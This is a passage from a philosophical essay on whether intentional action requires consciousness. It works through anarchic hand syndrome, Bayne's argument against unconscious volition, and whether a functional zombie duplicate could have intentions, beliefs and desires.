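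If this principle were true, nothing could act intentionally on what it saw without experiencing something. But Wu offers it only as a possibility. His argument removes a reason for thinking that D.F.'s guidance is unconscious without giving much reason to think that it is conscious. The principle would also be a poor test of whether a machine is conscious. If we had to know whether the machine was conscious before we could say that it acted intentionally, the principle would not help us find out. If we could identify its intentional actions in some other way, we would have to conclude that it was conscious without any independent evidence.

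### What D.F. was trying to do

Even if the state guiding D.F.'s hand is unconscious, Shepherd (2015) argues in *Conscious Control over Action* that this would not displace conscious control. He distinguishes carrying out a plan, which includes details such as setting the grip, from the executive work of making, monitoring and revising it. This work continues after the movement begins, because plans leave things out and circumstances change. A person may also be conscious of some of the details as she carries them out.

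Shepherd counts an action as consciously controlled if conscious states make a critical contribution to it. Roughly, this means that the agent matches her behaviour to her plan better across similar circumstances when those states are present than when they are absent. Unconscious processes can be just as necessary to such an action. Hardly anyone feels their vision adjusting their fingers by a millimetre, so it is not very surprising that unconscious processes set the grip.

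Shepherd cites a study of experienced golfers to support a role for consciousness during movement. The golfers attempted five-foot putts until they missed, holing 23 on average. They kept their eyes fixed on the target for more than 800 milliseconds during the stroke on successful putts, compared with 560 on the miss. Steady visual attention seems to have helped them while they were moving, and golfers do experience concentrating on the ball. But Shepherd acknowledges that the study doesn't show whether conscious processes control this attention.

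His distinction between planning an action and carrying it out fits D.F. well. When the experimenters asked her to post the card, she understood and set out to do it. She knew that there was a slot in front of her and could have said what she was trying to do, but she could not report the angle that her wrist had to match. On Wu's account, the angle of the wrist is usually an automatic feature of an action anyway. The experiments may therefore show that unexperienced information can guide the details of an intentional action, but D.F. had a conscious goal in all of them.

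T.N. comes a little closer to doing so, because he could not have intended to avoid obstacles that he didn't know were there. But he did intend to walk down the corridor, so Davidson could say that his swerve round an obstacle was intentional as part of that walk but not as a way of avoiding the obstacle.

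## The anarchic hand: goal-directed movement the patient disowns

D.F. meant to post the card, even though she couldn't report what guided her wrist. In anarchic hand syndrome, a patient's hand makes skilful movements that the patient doesn't mean to make. In *The anarchic hand*, Della Sala (2005) describes a dinner with a patient, Mrs GP, and her family. Mrs GP's left hand suddenly put some leftover fish-bones into her mouth. A little later, while she was begging it not to embarrass her again, it grabbed the ice cream her brother was licking. She fought it with her right hand, and the ice cream ended up on the floor.

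In *Against Unconscious Volition*, the philosopher Tim Bayne (2024) cites a hand that lifted a cup of tea to the patient's lips although the patient knew it was too hot to drink, and another that took hold of the steering wheel while the patient was driving. Patients often use the good hand to hold the other one down. A woman known as VR had to prise objects out of her left hand with her right, and said, "This left hand is stealing and this one is giving back." Patients say that the hand has a mind of its own, but they don't deny that it is part of their body. Neurologists now tend to reserve the term "alien hand" for people who feel that the hand isn't theirs.

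Della Sala and colleagues reviewed 39 detailed cases. Most of the patients had damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobe on the side opposite the affected hand, centred on the supplementary motor area. This area seems to help turn a person's own intentions into movements, while the lateral premotor cortex, further out, deals more with movements prompted by the surroundings. In a 1991 experiment, monkeys pressed buttons in a sequence, either following lights or from memory. The movements were the same, but cells in the supplementary motor area were more active when the monkeys worked from memory, and cells in the premotor cortex were more active when they followed the lights. Damage to the supplementary motor area might therefore leave the hand responding to whatever is within reach.

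The syndrome also occurs after damage further back in the brain. Pacella, Bertagnoli and colleagues (2024), in *Anarchy in the brain*, compared VR with two other patients and found almost no overlap in the grey matter they had lost. The three patients probably shared damage to long-range connections, both within the right hemisphere and between the hemispheres.

### A goal without an owner

The hand's behaviour is purposeful by the standards of the 1943 paper on purpose, and it probably involves negative feedback, since the hand can bring a full cup to someone's lips. In a 2007 paper on the syndrome, Pacherie thinks the patients' mechanisms for detecting and correcting errors are intact, because the hand moves so proficiently. Yet it seems wrong to say that the patient is trying to drink the tea.

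Frankfurt can say that a mechanism in the patient guides the hand and the patient doesn't, as with the pupil of the eye. But a person never widens her pupils in the way she reaches for a lamp. The anarchic hand uses the same muscles as a deliberate reach, and presumably many of the same motor routines, so we can't tell from these alone whether the movement is the patient's.

Frankfurt's example of the coasting driver makes the difficulty worse, because the patient too is prepared to intervene, often successfully, with her good hand. She might, for example, let the anarchic hand lift a cup that she knows has cooled. If being prepared to intervene is enough for guidance, as it is for the driver, then she is guiding the hand, though to her it may be no different from having a nurse hold the cup.

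### Bayne's argument against unconscious volition

Bayne uses the syndrome to argue that volition has to be conscious. He defines a volition, roughly, as a representation that starts and guides behaviour. It exists only while it is having an effect, unlike an intention, which a person can keep while asleep. He uses "conscious" to mean phenomenally conscious, though the experience may be only a faint background sense of doing something.

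Some representation of a goal must be guiding the anarchic hand, and it appears to be unconscious. Patients seem to learn what the hand is doing by watching it, much as they would learn what another person is doing. If this representation is a volition, there are unconscious volitions. Bayne denies that the representation is a volition, because objects trigger the hand's movements regardless of what the patient believes and intends.

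Bayne contrasts the anarchic hand with ordinary weakness of will. A man who has sworn off sugar may "find himself" reaching for a doughnut at an office party, but he experiences the reaching as his own, which is why he feels guilty. He would keep his hands in his pockets if someone told him the doughnut was poisonous or offered him a million dollars to resist it. Bayne knows of no evidence that such a warning or offer would affect an anarchic hand, and thinks the patient would have to sit on the hand to stop it.

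He then gives what he calls the master argument:

1. Volition belongs to the whole person.
2. Whatever belongs to the whole person must be able to contribute to central coordinating agency.
3. Only conscious representations can contribute to central coordinating agency.
4. So unconscious volitions are not possible.

Central coordinating agency is, roughly, whatever combines a person's perceptions, beliefs and aims to control what she does. Bayne treats the first premise as self-evident, and it is hard to dispute if "volition" means the person's own willing.

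Bayne takes the second premise from Tyler Burge by way of Ian Phillips, partly because the other standard way of separating the person from her parts appeals to consciousness, which would assume what he wants to prove. But his version is stronger than its sources, neither of which makes availability to central coordinating agency a strict requirement. According to Phillips and Block (2016), in *Debate on Unconscious Perception*, Burge holds that whether a representation belongs to the individual depends "paradigmatically" on this availability, and Burge doesn't require consciousness for this. Phillips himself calls availability our best evidence that a representation is the individual's.

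### Does central coordination need consciousness?

Bayne is talking about experience, not access, so he doesn't treat the third premise as true by definition. He first supports it with a claim about perception. Unconscious information can speed up or slow down a person's thinking, but he says she has to make it conscious to bring it into rational contact with her judgements and intentions. D.F.'s inability to report the angle of the slot would be an example. Bayne thinks the same is true of volition.

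Bayne also discusses Pete, a father who normally drops his son Oscar at kindergarten on the way to work. One day the kindergarten is closed, so Pete has to keep Oscar with him. Preoccupied with work, he parks and walks to his office, leaving Oscar asleep in the back of the car in midsummer, and Oscar dies. Unlike the anarchic hand patient, Pete is aware of what he is doing. He errs because his knowledge that Oscar is in the car, and his intention to look after him, do not produce the conscious thoughts they should. Bayne takes this as further reason to think that consciousness makes representations available for coordination.

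The example doesn't show that much. Pete's knowledge was dormant, so it was neither conscious nor doing anything. To learn whether consciousness matters, we would have to see whether Pete went back to the car when the knowledge became active without becoming conscious.

Pete's case also raises a problem for the whole argument. His knowledge that Oscar was in the car wasn't conscious, but it was surely his, and not just a state of some part of his brain. If it meets the second premise, that must be because it *could* have contributed to coordination by prompting a conscious thought. But then an unconscious volition could meet it in the same way, by being able to become conscious, and the conclusion doesn't follow. If Bayne instead requires a state to be able to contribute just as it is, Pete's knowledge fails the test and isn't Pete's. Bayne could apply the stricter test only to states that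 are active at the time, since he thinks dormant and active states differ in kind. He would then have to explain why an active state must pass a stricter test to belong to someone.

Shepherd and Mylopoulos, in *Unconscious Perception and Central Coordinating Agency*, challenge the third premise more directly. They propose that a representation is available to central coordinating agency if the agent can exploit it for guidance, a condition they define without reference to experience. It means that the representation tends to contribute to her control of what she is doing, partly because it is coherently sensitive to the other representations involved in that control, or they are to it.

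Shepherd and Mylopoulos think some unconscious vision meets this requirement. In a 1991 experiment by Umberto Castiello and colleagues, people reached for a target that sometimes jumped to a new place, and said "tah!" when they noticed the jump. They spoke more than 300 milliseconds after their hands began to correct course. Phillips attributes such corrections to a semi-autonomous subsystem. Shepherd and Mylopoulos reply, following Wu, that an action can have automatic features, and add that skilled people deliberately train quick responses and then use them flexibly.

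They seem right that being automatic doesn't disqualify a process. But the people in the experiment, like D.F., had a conscious aim. Unconscious guidance of the details may refute the third premise as Bayne words it, but it isn't an example of an unconscious volition.

Even if the third premise is true of people, it doesn't follow that every possible agent needs conscious volitions. Mammals' muscles get oxygen only from the blood, but insects' muscles get it through air tubes, so a biologist who had studied only mammals would be wrong to call blood essential to a working muscle. Bayne's evidence is similarly about how information moves through human minds. When setting up the question, he says that volition might have to be conscious in some kinds of mind and unconscious in others. To conclude that volition is *essentially* conscious, he needs a further argument that only experience could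 make information available in the required way, and he doesn't supply one.

### Mele, Rosenthal and Carruthers

Mele and the philosopher David Rosenthal think that volitions can be unconscious, and both draw on experiments that Benjamin Libet ran in the 1980s. Libet asked people to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it and to note when they first became aware of the urge or decision to move, while he recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity at the scalp. The build-up began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but people reported becoming aware of their decision only about 200 milliseconds before it.

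Rosenthal concludes that the volition already existed during the 350 milliseconds in between, and became conscious later. Mele argues that once we accept that the intention to act now needn't be conscious, the delay doesn't threaten free will.

Bayne gives two other explanations of the readiness potential. It might be only an urge, which people may or may not act on. Researchers find it by averaging the brain activity recorded before movements, so, as Mele himself points out, they don't know how often it occurs without a movement following. Or it might be a by-product of the averaging, as Aaron Schurger and colleagues argue. If you recorded the water level in a choppy harbour and lined up the recordings by the moment a wave came over the wall, the average would show the water rising beforehand, even if the waves were random. Similarly, if brain activity fluctuates at random and a movement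 starts when the activity crosses a threshold, the average will show a build-up that no decision produced.

These are good reasons not to treat Libet's results as evidence of unconscious volition, but they don't rule it out. Rosenthal also argues for it without relying on the experiments. He thinks a mental state is conscious only if the person is suitably aware of being in it. Since she could be in the state without that awareness, no state is essentially conscious. Bayne replies, following Ernest Sosa, that we may be conscious of our conscious states only in the sense in which we smile our smiles, without a second state directed at the first. The dispute depends on which theory of consciousness is right, and the anarchic hand doesn't help settle that.

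Peter Carruthers goes further, saying in an interview with Scientific American that decisions, intentions and goals "never become conscious". On his view, inner speech and mental images do become conscious, and people learn what they have decided by interpreting them. His paper *The illusion of conscious will* (2007) rejects many of the psychologist Daniel Wegner's arguments against conscious will but finds more promise in one based on how constantly people interpret themselves. Some evidence fits his view. Pacherie mentions that young children who reach a goal by luck will say they meant to do it all along. But people could sometimes work out their intentions by interpreting themselves and at other times be directly aware of them.

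Bayne notes that Carruthers claims only that the way human minds are built rules out conscious will, not that will is unconscious by nature. Even so, if Carruthers is right and Bayne's premises are true, people have no volitions. Giving up the third premise would be much more reasonable than accepting that conclusion.

### Pacing, doodling and expertise

People pace while lost in thought, or doodle while on the phone. Some experts report being barely aware of what they are doing when they perform well. If people have no experience of doing these things, Bayne must either accept that volitions can be unconscious or deny that the person is acting.

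He does neither. He argues that a person who is pacing would stop if she noticed a venomous snake in the corner, so the pacing is hers in a way that an anarchic hand's movements aren't. He also says that she is aware of pacing, at the edge of her attention. Experts too are aware of what they are doing, but in larger units. A novice driver might attend to each movement of her foot, while an experienced one is aware only of overtaking a lorry. On this view, expertise changes which representations count as volitions, but volitions are still conscious. A long-distance driver who can't remember the last hour may have experienced it and kept no memory of it.

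This is possible, but it is hard to see what would count against it, because a report of no awareness might always mean that the awareness was faint or has been forgotten. The snake example is a reason to call the pacing hers, since it shows that what she notices and cares about can stop her legs, but it doesn't show whether she experiences the pacing.

### Integration as the missing ingredient

Bayne's own reasons for excluding the anarchic hand suggest a simpler diagnosis. Perhaps its movements aren't the patient's acts because they aren't sensitive to her other goals and beliefs, and they feel foreign to her for the same reason. Felt agency would then be a sign that a movement is integrated with those goals and beliefs, but it wouldn't be what makes the movement an action. This would also help with the question Frankfurt left open, since shivering isn't sensitive to a person's other goals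 either.

Integration has to mean that the person's other goals and beliefs would make a difference to the act if enough were at stake. It can't require that an act agree with everything she wants, or eating the doughnut would not be an act. The anarchic hand mostly fails this test, though not as completely as Bayne supposes. In *Contextual bottom-up and implicit top-down modulation of anarchic hand syndrome*, Moro, Pernigo and colleagues (2015) moved objects towards VR's left hand 133 times. Some objects were harmless, like an unlit candle, and others were dangerous, like a lit candle, a saw or a broken glass. The hand stayed still significantly more often when the object was dangerous. It never grasped the sharp part of a knife or the broken glass, and it drew back from the flame.

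So the hand is sensitive to danger that is in plain view. But the poisoned doughnut looks like any other doughnut, and the patient can learn of the danger only by being told. Pacherie describes a patient whose hand did respond to speech. He gripped the examiner's fingers and could not let go however hard he tried, but let go at once when the examiner ordered him to. This fits the idea that the hand is cut off from his goals in particular, and not from everything he understands.

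Brain scans give the diagnosis a little more support. Jenkinson, Edelstyn and colleagues, in *Anarchic hand with abnormal agency following right inferior parietal lobe damage*, cite a study of a man whose left fingers sometimes moved without his willing it. These movements occurred with activity in the primary motor cortex alone, whereas willed movements of the same hand involved parietal and premotor areas on both sides of the brain. But his fingers were only bending and straightening, so the result may not hold for goal-directed movements such as taking ice cream.

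Utilisation behaviour is harder for the integration view to explain. Patients with it, often after frontal damage on both sides, also use whatever objects they see, but they don't disown what they do. One patient put on three pairs of glasses at once because the examiner had set them in front of him. Another peeled and ate an apple during a test, although he had just finished eating and thought the apple belonged to the examiner. Asked why, he said, "Because it is here." His eating was about as poorly connected to his needs and beliefs as what Mrs GP's hand did with the fish-bones was to hers, yet we naturally say that he ate the apple.

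Pacherie's explanation is that these patients have lost the ability to form intentions of their own, so the behaviour has no intentions to conflict with. Anarchic hand patients can still form intentions, and experience their will as powerless over the hand. This contrast supports the idea that the feeling of foreignness comes from a conflict. It also suggests that integration is a lack of conflict within the person, since the apple-eater's two hands and his answers were all consistent with one another. That is a weaker condition than responsiveness to goals and beliefs, and a defender of integration has to choose between them. If integration requires responsiveness, the man may not have been acting when he ate the apple.

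Conflict can make healthy people disown a movement too. *Absent minds and absent agents* (Cheyne et al., 2009) describes a task in which people who made slips of attention felt much less in control and tended to blame the errant hand, which surprised and annoyed them. Jarrett (2009), in *Simulating anarchic hand syndrome in the lab*, notes that only 16 people took part and that brushing one's teeth on autopilot doesn't feel like this. The integration view roughly predicts this difference, because toothbrushing doesn't usually go against what the person has just decided to do.

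Conflict is not always present, however. A patient of Todd Feinberg's complained that his right hand made movements before he had intended them, though he later did intend them. Pacella and colleagues think the central problem in the syndrome is that patients can monitor the movement but are unaware of being the source of the intention behind it. This would explain Feinberg's patient well. But if the patient really does have an intention of his own that he is unaware of, it looks like exactly the unconscious volition that Bayne says is impossible.

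### Separating integration from felt agency

In a typical anarchic hand, integration and felt agency are both missing, so the syndrome alone can't show which matters. Cases where a person has one without the other are more useful.

| Case | Does it answer to the person's other goals and beliefs? | Does it feel like the person's own doing? |
|---|---|---|
| Eating a doughnut against a resolution | Yes, if the stakes are high enough | Yes |
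| Anarchic hand | Hardly | No |
| Utilisation behaviour | Hardly | Apparently, since patients don't disown it |
| LX lifting her finger when asked | Yes | Only weakly |

LX, the patient in the bottom row, was a 26-year-old woman whose left hand pulled her hair and took food out of her supermarket trolley. Jenkinson and colleagues asked her to lift and lower the index finger of that hand while she watched it on a screen. She did so, then rated how much she felt in control of the movement, from −3 to +3. Eight healthy people felt strongly in control. LX's ratings never went above +1 in any part of the experiment, even when she was moving on purpose and the screen showed the movement accurately.

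LX understood the request and complied, so it would be odd to deny that she lifted her finger. This is some evidence that a movement can be a person's own act even with very little feeling of agency. But she had lost nearly all sense of position in that arm, which alone could have lowered her ratings. She may also have been conscious of deciding to move, which Bayne would call the volition.

A better test would use an anarchic hand and information that the patient can get only by being told. An experimenter could put two identical covered cups in front of her and say which one held scalding tea. If the hand took both cups equally often, her beliefs would not be affecting its choice. If it avoided the hot one, and switched when the experimenter told her that the cups had changed places, her beliefs would be affecting its choice. After each trial, she could say whether she had moved the hand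 or it had moved by itself.

If felt agency is a consequence of integration, it should return as the patient's knowledge and wishes begin to affect what the hand does. A patient who came to feel that she was moving the hand while it still reached for the scalding tea would be evidence against this. Moro and colleagues found that VR's hand stayed still more often when she watched it in a mirror, and researchers could test whether the mirror also changes how the movements feel.

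The most interesting result would be a hand that reliably avoided the scalding tea and stopped when she wanted it to, but still seemed to her to move by itself. Bayne would have to say that she was not moving it, unless he found a faint experience of agency that she had failed to report. On the integration view, she would be moving it and would be wrong to think otherwise. The second verdict seems more plausible, because the hand would now be doing what she wanted, based on what she knew.

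## The philosophical zombie: does intention need experience?

D.F. had a conscious goal when she posted the card, and patients with an anarchic hand are conscious, though the hand moves against their wishes. No known patient has lost all experience and kept every other function, so philosophers have imagined one. A philosophical zombie functions exactly as a person does but experiences nothing. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) describes one touching a hot stove. It screams and pulls its hand away but feels no pain. It has access consciousness, because it can use the information that the stove is hot in whatever it does next, but it lacks phenomenal consciousness.

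There are two versions of the zombie. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* describes David Chalmers's version, which is physically identical to a person. Ned Block's example of the functional version is Commander Data, the android from *Star Trek*, who works much as we do but has a silicon brain. Block thinks we have no idea how to find out whether Data is conscious. The functional version is enough for a question about agency, because theories of feedback, guidance, control and selection are about how a system regulates its behaviour, not what it is made of.

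### Ruth and her duplicate

Suppose Ruth is making bread and takes a jar of flour down from a shelf. Her zombie duplicate, in a kitchen just like hers, does the same.

| Criterion | What the duplicate does | What a critic could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback | Its hand corrects course as it nears the jar | Nothing |
| Frankfurt's guidance | It is ready to catch the jar if it slips | Whether there is an agent to do the guiding |
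| Shepherd's control | It gets the jar down safely exactly as often as Ruth does across varied circumstances | Whether any of its states represents this as something to be done |
| Wu's selection | Its plan to bake settles which jar it takes, and habit settles which hand it uses | Whether it has perceptions and memories of its own |
| Integration | It leaves the jar alone if a neighbour says there are weevils in the flour | Whether it has any beliefs or goals |

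The middle column follows from the definition of a zombie. If the duplicate dropped the jar more often than Ruth, it would not be a functional duplicate. People disagree about the right-hand column because most of the theories use words such as "agent" and "represents", which some may think apply only to a being with experience.

Semler argues that beliefs, desires and intentions do not need experience. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and uses this belief when she packs her passport for Zurich, but having the belief does not feel like anything. Thea wants a marker to write on a whiteboard, and this desire need not feel like anything either. When Ambre raises her arm, the arm may feel heavy, but Semler denies that the intention has a feel of its own.

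Semler says she only has to show that some beliefs, desires and intentions involve no experience. That wouldn't show that a zombie could have them, because Kaitlyn, Thea and Ambre are all conscious. An unfelt belief might count as a belief only because of its connections with conscious thoughts, just as someone who never plays a match can be a reserve goalkeeper only because other people play football. Semler's better argument is that the most popular theories define belief without reference to experience, by what a state represents, by patterns of behaviour or by causal role. Her opponents think these theories leave out what makes a state about anything.

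### Can a zombie's plan be about flour?

Horgan and Tienson (2002) reject the common view that what a mental state is about is independent of what it feels like. A person can hear "Visiting relatives can be boring" as a remark about guests or about going to see one's family. The experience differs between the two readings even though the sounds are the same. They conclude that the meaning is part of the experience.

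They then ask you to imagine a brain in a vat whose experiences exactly match yours. They argue that if you think the picture behind you is crooked, the brain thinks so too, even though it has never been near a picture. They call content fixed by experience alone "phenomenal intentionality".

The brain in the vat is the reverse of the zombie, since it has a person's experience but no body to act with. If Horgan and Tienson are right about the brain, experience is enough for content, but it doesn't follow that content needs experience. Denying that the zombie has goals requires the stronger theory described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality*, on which every state that is about something is either an experience or importantly related to one.

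The most influential argument for the stronger theory uses an example from the American philosopher W. V. Quine. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also a collection of undetached rabbit parts. A creature that responds to one also responds to the other, so its causal relations to its surroundings don't seem to determine which of them its inner states represent. Horgan and Tienson think that a person's thought is definitely about rabbits, because thinking about rabbits feels different from thinking about collections of rabbit parts. If only experience can make this difference, there is no fact about what the zombie plans to do. The same problem arose when the torpedo homed in on a decoy, since nothing in the loop determined whether its target was a ship or a noise.

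In *The Mental Lives of Zombies*, the philosopher Declan Smithies admits that nobody has explained in purely causal terms how a state gets a definite content. He still rejects the argument, because scientists already explain behaviour by states whose content doesn't seem to come from experience. One of his examples is the state that sets a person's grip correctly when an illusion makes a disc look the wrong size, though Wu later questioned whether such states are unconscious. Smithies's other example, bees and desert ants, avoids this doubt because researchers can explain how an ant behaves by what the ant represents, without first settling whether ants are conscious.

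A functionalist can also say that the zombie's plans are definite enough to be plans. Anyone who catches a rabbit also catches its parts, so a plan to catch the rabbit succeeds exactly when a plan to catch its parts does. When a difference in content does affect success, as with flour and icing sugar, it shows up in what the zombie does. If the zombie takes down icing sugar by mistake, it reads the label, puts the jar back and keeps looking, whereas the torpedo had no such second check.

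Experience also may not make human thoughts as definite as Horgan and Tienson suppose. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, argue that experience would have to vary with content in a way that Horgan and Tienson's examples do not establish. Even if thinking about rabbits has its own feel, we still need an explanation of how that feel rules out the thought being about a collection of rabbit parts.

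### Beliefs that give reasons

Smithies therefore accepts that zombies can have states that represent things. He denies that these states are beliefs, because a belief can commit a person to a conclusion. Adapting an example from Stephen Stich, he imagines a woman who believes that if a certain rule of grammar holds, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is mistaken. If the rule is merely stored in the part of her brain that processes language, she has no reason to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken.

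Smithies then supposes that the stored rule is fully connected to her reasoning, so that she is disposed to draw the conclusion, but that she still can't consciously judge that the rule holds. He thinks she would be irrational to draw the conclusion. He concludes that the stored rule is not a belief unless its content is accessible to consciousness, however much we add to its causal role.

Smithies seems right about this woman, but she lacks more than an experience. She can't say why she thinks Chomsky is mistaken, and she can't check the rule against other sentences. A zombie could do both, and could give up the rule if given a counterexample. To reach his conclusion about zombies, Smithies needs the further premise that only states related to experience are open to introspection. Bayne made a similar assumption about central coordination. A functionalist will reply that the zombie reports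 on its own states as accurately as a person does.

Smithies's theory of belief also fits poorly with how we explain action. He analyses beliefs as dispositions to make conscious judgements. In an example he takes from Christopher Peacocke, an academic on a hiring committee sincerely judges that foreign degrees are as good as domestic ones, but votes as though they were worse. Smithies says she may not believe they are worse and may only behave in many respects as if she did. Yet she votes intentionally, and a state that works like a belief explains how she votes. If people can act intentionally on such states, it is hard to see why a zombie couldn't.

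### The robot with nothing to gain

Even if the zombie's plans have definite contents, carrying them out may not matter to it. Psychologists call the pleasant or unpleasant character of an experience its valence. In *The Role of Valence in Intentionality*, Anderson (2017) considers whether a being without valence could have real thoughts and goals.

Anderson starts with a robot called Frp, which the philosopher William Robinson imagined in 1992. Told to collect a prescription, Frp finds a map, takes the right buses, pays at the pharmacy and brings the medicine back. Robinson imagines someone objecting that if something without feelings bought, cooked and consumed chops, its performance would have "a hollow core of pointlessness". Ruth takes down the flour to make bread, and perhaps she makes bread because she enjoys eating it. According to the objection, without that enjoyment, taking down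 the flour and making the bread would be pointless too.

Robinson thinks Frp's words have genuine content. Anderson explores the opposite view by imagining a creature called Aval, which is conscious of what it perceives and believes but never finds anything pleasant or unpleasant. When Aval "fears" something, it is only disposed to avoid it. Anderson suggests that Aval has more in common with an unconscious robot than with a normal person, but admits he may end up accepting that Aval has real thoughts. If Aval has no goals, consciousness is not enough for having goals, and the zombie's real deficiency is that nothing feels good or bad to it.

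Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, gives the argument a firmer basis. On this theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure in it when you imagine it. A zombie feels no pleasure, so it desires nothing. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, argue that desires give us reasons to act only insofar as they are dispositions to have feelings such as attraction and aversion. On this view, a zombie could have desires that move it, but they would give it no reason to do anything.

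Semler argues against pleasure-based theories of desire on the grounds that a cause is distinct from its effect, so if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure can't be the desire. This doesn't refute Smithies, who identifies desire with a disposition to feel pleasure, not with the pleasure itself. Fragility is similarly a disposition to break, which a glass has before it breaks.

The more serious functionalist reply is that the usefulness of pleasure and pain does not depend on how they feel. Shaw (2021), in *Do affective desires provide reasons for action?*, doubts that the feel of attraction and aversion explains why they matter to what it is rational to do, and proposes looking at their function instead. In people, pleasure and pain help to rank outcomes and change later choices, and by definition something in the zombie does the same. Anderson grants that a robot could calculate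 the chance of a flood in May before planting roses in April, and decide not to plant them because there would be "no point".

In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers says that valence plays a part in nearly all human decision making, but that desires involving pleasure are quite distinct from goal states. If so, a being might have goals without such desires.

The argument also depends on what it means for an action to have a point for someone. If it means that they would be glad to succeed, the zombie's actions have no point. But people also pursue things they are not glad about. A man numb with grief may pack his daughter's lunch and take no pleasure in the thought of it. Smithies could say that the man is still disposed to feel pleasure and that grief is suppressing it. Perhaps so, but we can say that he intends to pack the lunch without knowing this. Valence therefore seems to bear more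 on whether things go well or badly for him than on whether he has an intention.

### Knowing without looking

Ruth knows that she is taking down the flour without having to watch her arm. *Agents experience and knowledge*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that someone acting intentionally knows what she is doing, or at least what she is trying to do, without observing herself as others could. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe made this idea central to her book *Intention* (1957).

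The experience of acting might be the source of such knowledge. Horgan's *Causal Compatibilism about Agentive Phenomenology* describes what it is like to raise your hand and make a fist. You experience yourself as the source of the movement. You don't feel a wish and then find your hand rising, or watch the wish move your hand as you might watch one billiard ball hit another. If intending to do something requires such knowledge, and only this experience can provide it, then the zombie has no intentions.

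Philosophers disagree about whether acting intentionally requires such knowledge. Frey (2023) names Davidson and Keith Donnellan as early critics of the requirement. In Davidson's example, a man trying to make ten carbon copies doesn't know that he is making ten. But he does know that he is trying to, so the example doesn't refute the weaker version of the requirement.

The claim that only experience can provide this knowledge is more doubtful. Ruth's duplicate can also say, with its eyes shut, what it is doing, because its report comes from its plan and not from a view of its arm. A patient with an anarchic hand has to look to find out what the hand is doing. This difference between the duplicate and the patient is functional, and it is the one Anscombe's idea is about. The objection that the duplicate's reports express no knowledge because they are not really about anything only returns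 to the argument about rabbits.

Zhihan Li discusses a difficulty for Anscombe's example of writing with one's eyes shut. The writer still relies on the feel of the pen and paper, and it is unclear whether she could write at all if every sense were cut off. Researchers have tested something close to this by paralysing people and asking them to move.

### Trying to move while paralysed

In 1993 Simon Gandevia and colleagues gave themselves a drug that paralysed their muscles but left them fully conscious. When they tried to move a limb, they felt great effort, as though they were trying to shift an immense weight. When they tried to bend their fingers, the fingers seemed to straighten a little. They suspected that some signals from the muscles were still getting through. After they blocked these signals by cutting off the blood supply, the illusion of movement disappeared, but they still had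 the experience of trying.

In the same year, Robert Lansing and Robert Banzett paralysed four volunteers and asked them to breathe in, or to bend a thumb, as hard as they could. The volunteers were sure they had tried (one said, "I know my brain tried") but could not identify any sensation of effort in the muscles concerned.

Shepherd (2015), in *Conscious Action/Zombie Action*, uses these experiments to argue that the brain activity underlying the experience of trying is not distinct from the activity underlying actual trying. The main alternative is that a separate process produces the experience, perhaps by comparing the predicted results of a movement with the actual ones, as in the comparator model of the sense of agency. But the paralysed volunteers still had the experience when they were getting no such results from their muscles. Shepherd argues that if they had merely been anticipating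 the results, they should have felt something happening in the thumb or chest.

Shepherd finds further support in two studies of surgical patients. Itzhak Fried and colleagues (1991) electrically stimulated an area that includes the supplementary motor area in 13 patients. The patients felt urges to make specific movements, and often said a part of their body was about to move. A stronger current made it move. Michel Desmurget and colleagues (2009) stimulated part of the parietal lobe instead, and patients described a less specific desire or will to move. A stronger current made these patients feel that they had moved when they hadn't. Because even a stronger current never produced a movement, Desmurget and Angela Sirigu later inferred that such experiences arise before the brain puts together a motor command. Shepherd concludes only that stimulating this area can produce an experience closely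 related to trying, and he admits it is hard to tell whether the patients felt they were trying.

The paralysis experiments are good evidence that people don't learn that they are trying by checking whether they have moved. They are weaker evidence that the same brain activity is responsible for both trying and the experience of trying. The brain might send a copy of each effort to a separate system that produces the experience. A paralysed person would then still feel that she was trying, even if she felt nothing in her thumb.

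If Shepherd is right, a person's experience of trying doesn't come from a separate process that could be disabled while leaving her trying unchanged. But that would be a fact about how people are built. An incandescent bulb can't glow without getting hot, because the same filament produces the light and the heat, but an LED gives light with very little heat. A being with a different design might try without experiencing anything, and we can't find out whether it would from experiments on human brains.

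Shepherd's view doesn't rule out the zombie either. Chalmers's version has the same brain activity as a person, so if that activity is enough for trying, the zombie tries. Shepherd defines trying as directing effort towards carrying out an intention, a definition that doesn't require consciousness. He reports that on long walks he sometimes has no experience of trying to move his legs.

### What an imagined case can prove

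*The Mental Lives of Zombies* distinguishes three views of how experience is related to thinking.

| View | Is a functional duplicate without experience conceivable? | Is a zombie with beliefs conceivable? |
|---|---|---|
| Experience consists in playing a certain role in thinking | No | No |
| Thinking depends on experience | Yes | No |
| Neither depends on the other | Yes | Yes |

If the view in the top row is right, Ruth's duplicate would be conscious simply because it works as she does, so it couldn't have intentions without experience. A simpler being might still have them without experience, if forming and carrying out plans requires less than having experiences does.

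The zombie case doesn't settle which of the other two views is right either. By definition, the zombie has all of Ruth's functional states, but the two sides disagree about whether an intention is a functional state. Anyone who finds it obvious that the duplicate intends to bake bread has already taken a side. Imagining a case also doesn't show that it could happen. For example, someone who knows no chemistry can imagine water without hydrogen, though no such water could exist.

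Chalmers has suggested that some of the disagreement is about words. If "belief" implies experience, we can introduce "pseudobelief" for a state that is otherwise the same, and he thinks pseudobelief could play most of belief's role in explaining behaviour. We could introduce "pseudo-intention" in the same way. Suppose the zombie promises to bring a loaf to a party at seven, turns down another invitation and sets an alarm so that the dough doesn't rise for too long. We will expect it to bring the loaf at seven whether we call its state an intention or a pseudo-intention. Eric Schwitzgebel's view of belief suggests a third position, that the zombie has some of the dispositions that go with believing and lacks others, so there may be no definite answer to whether it believes.

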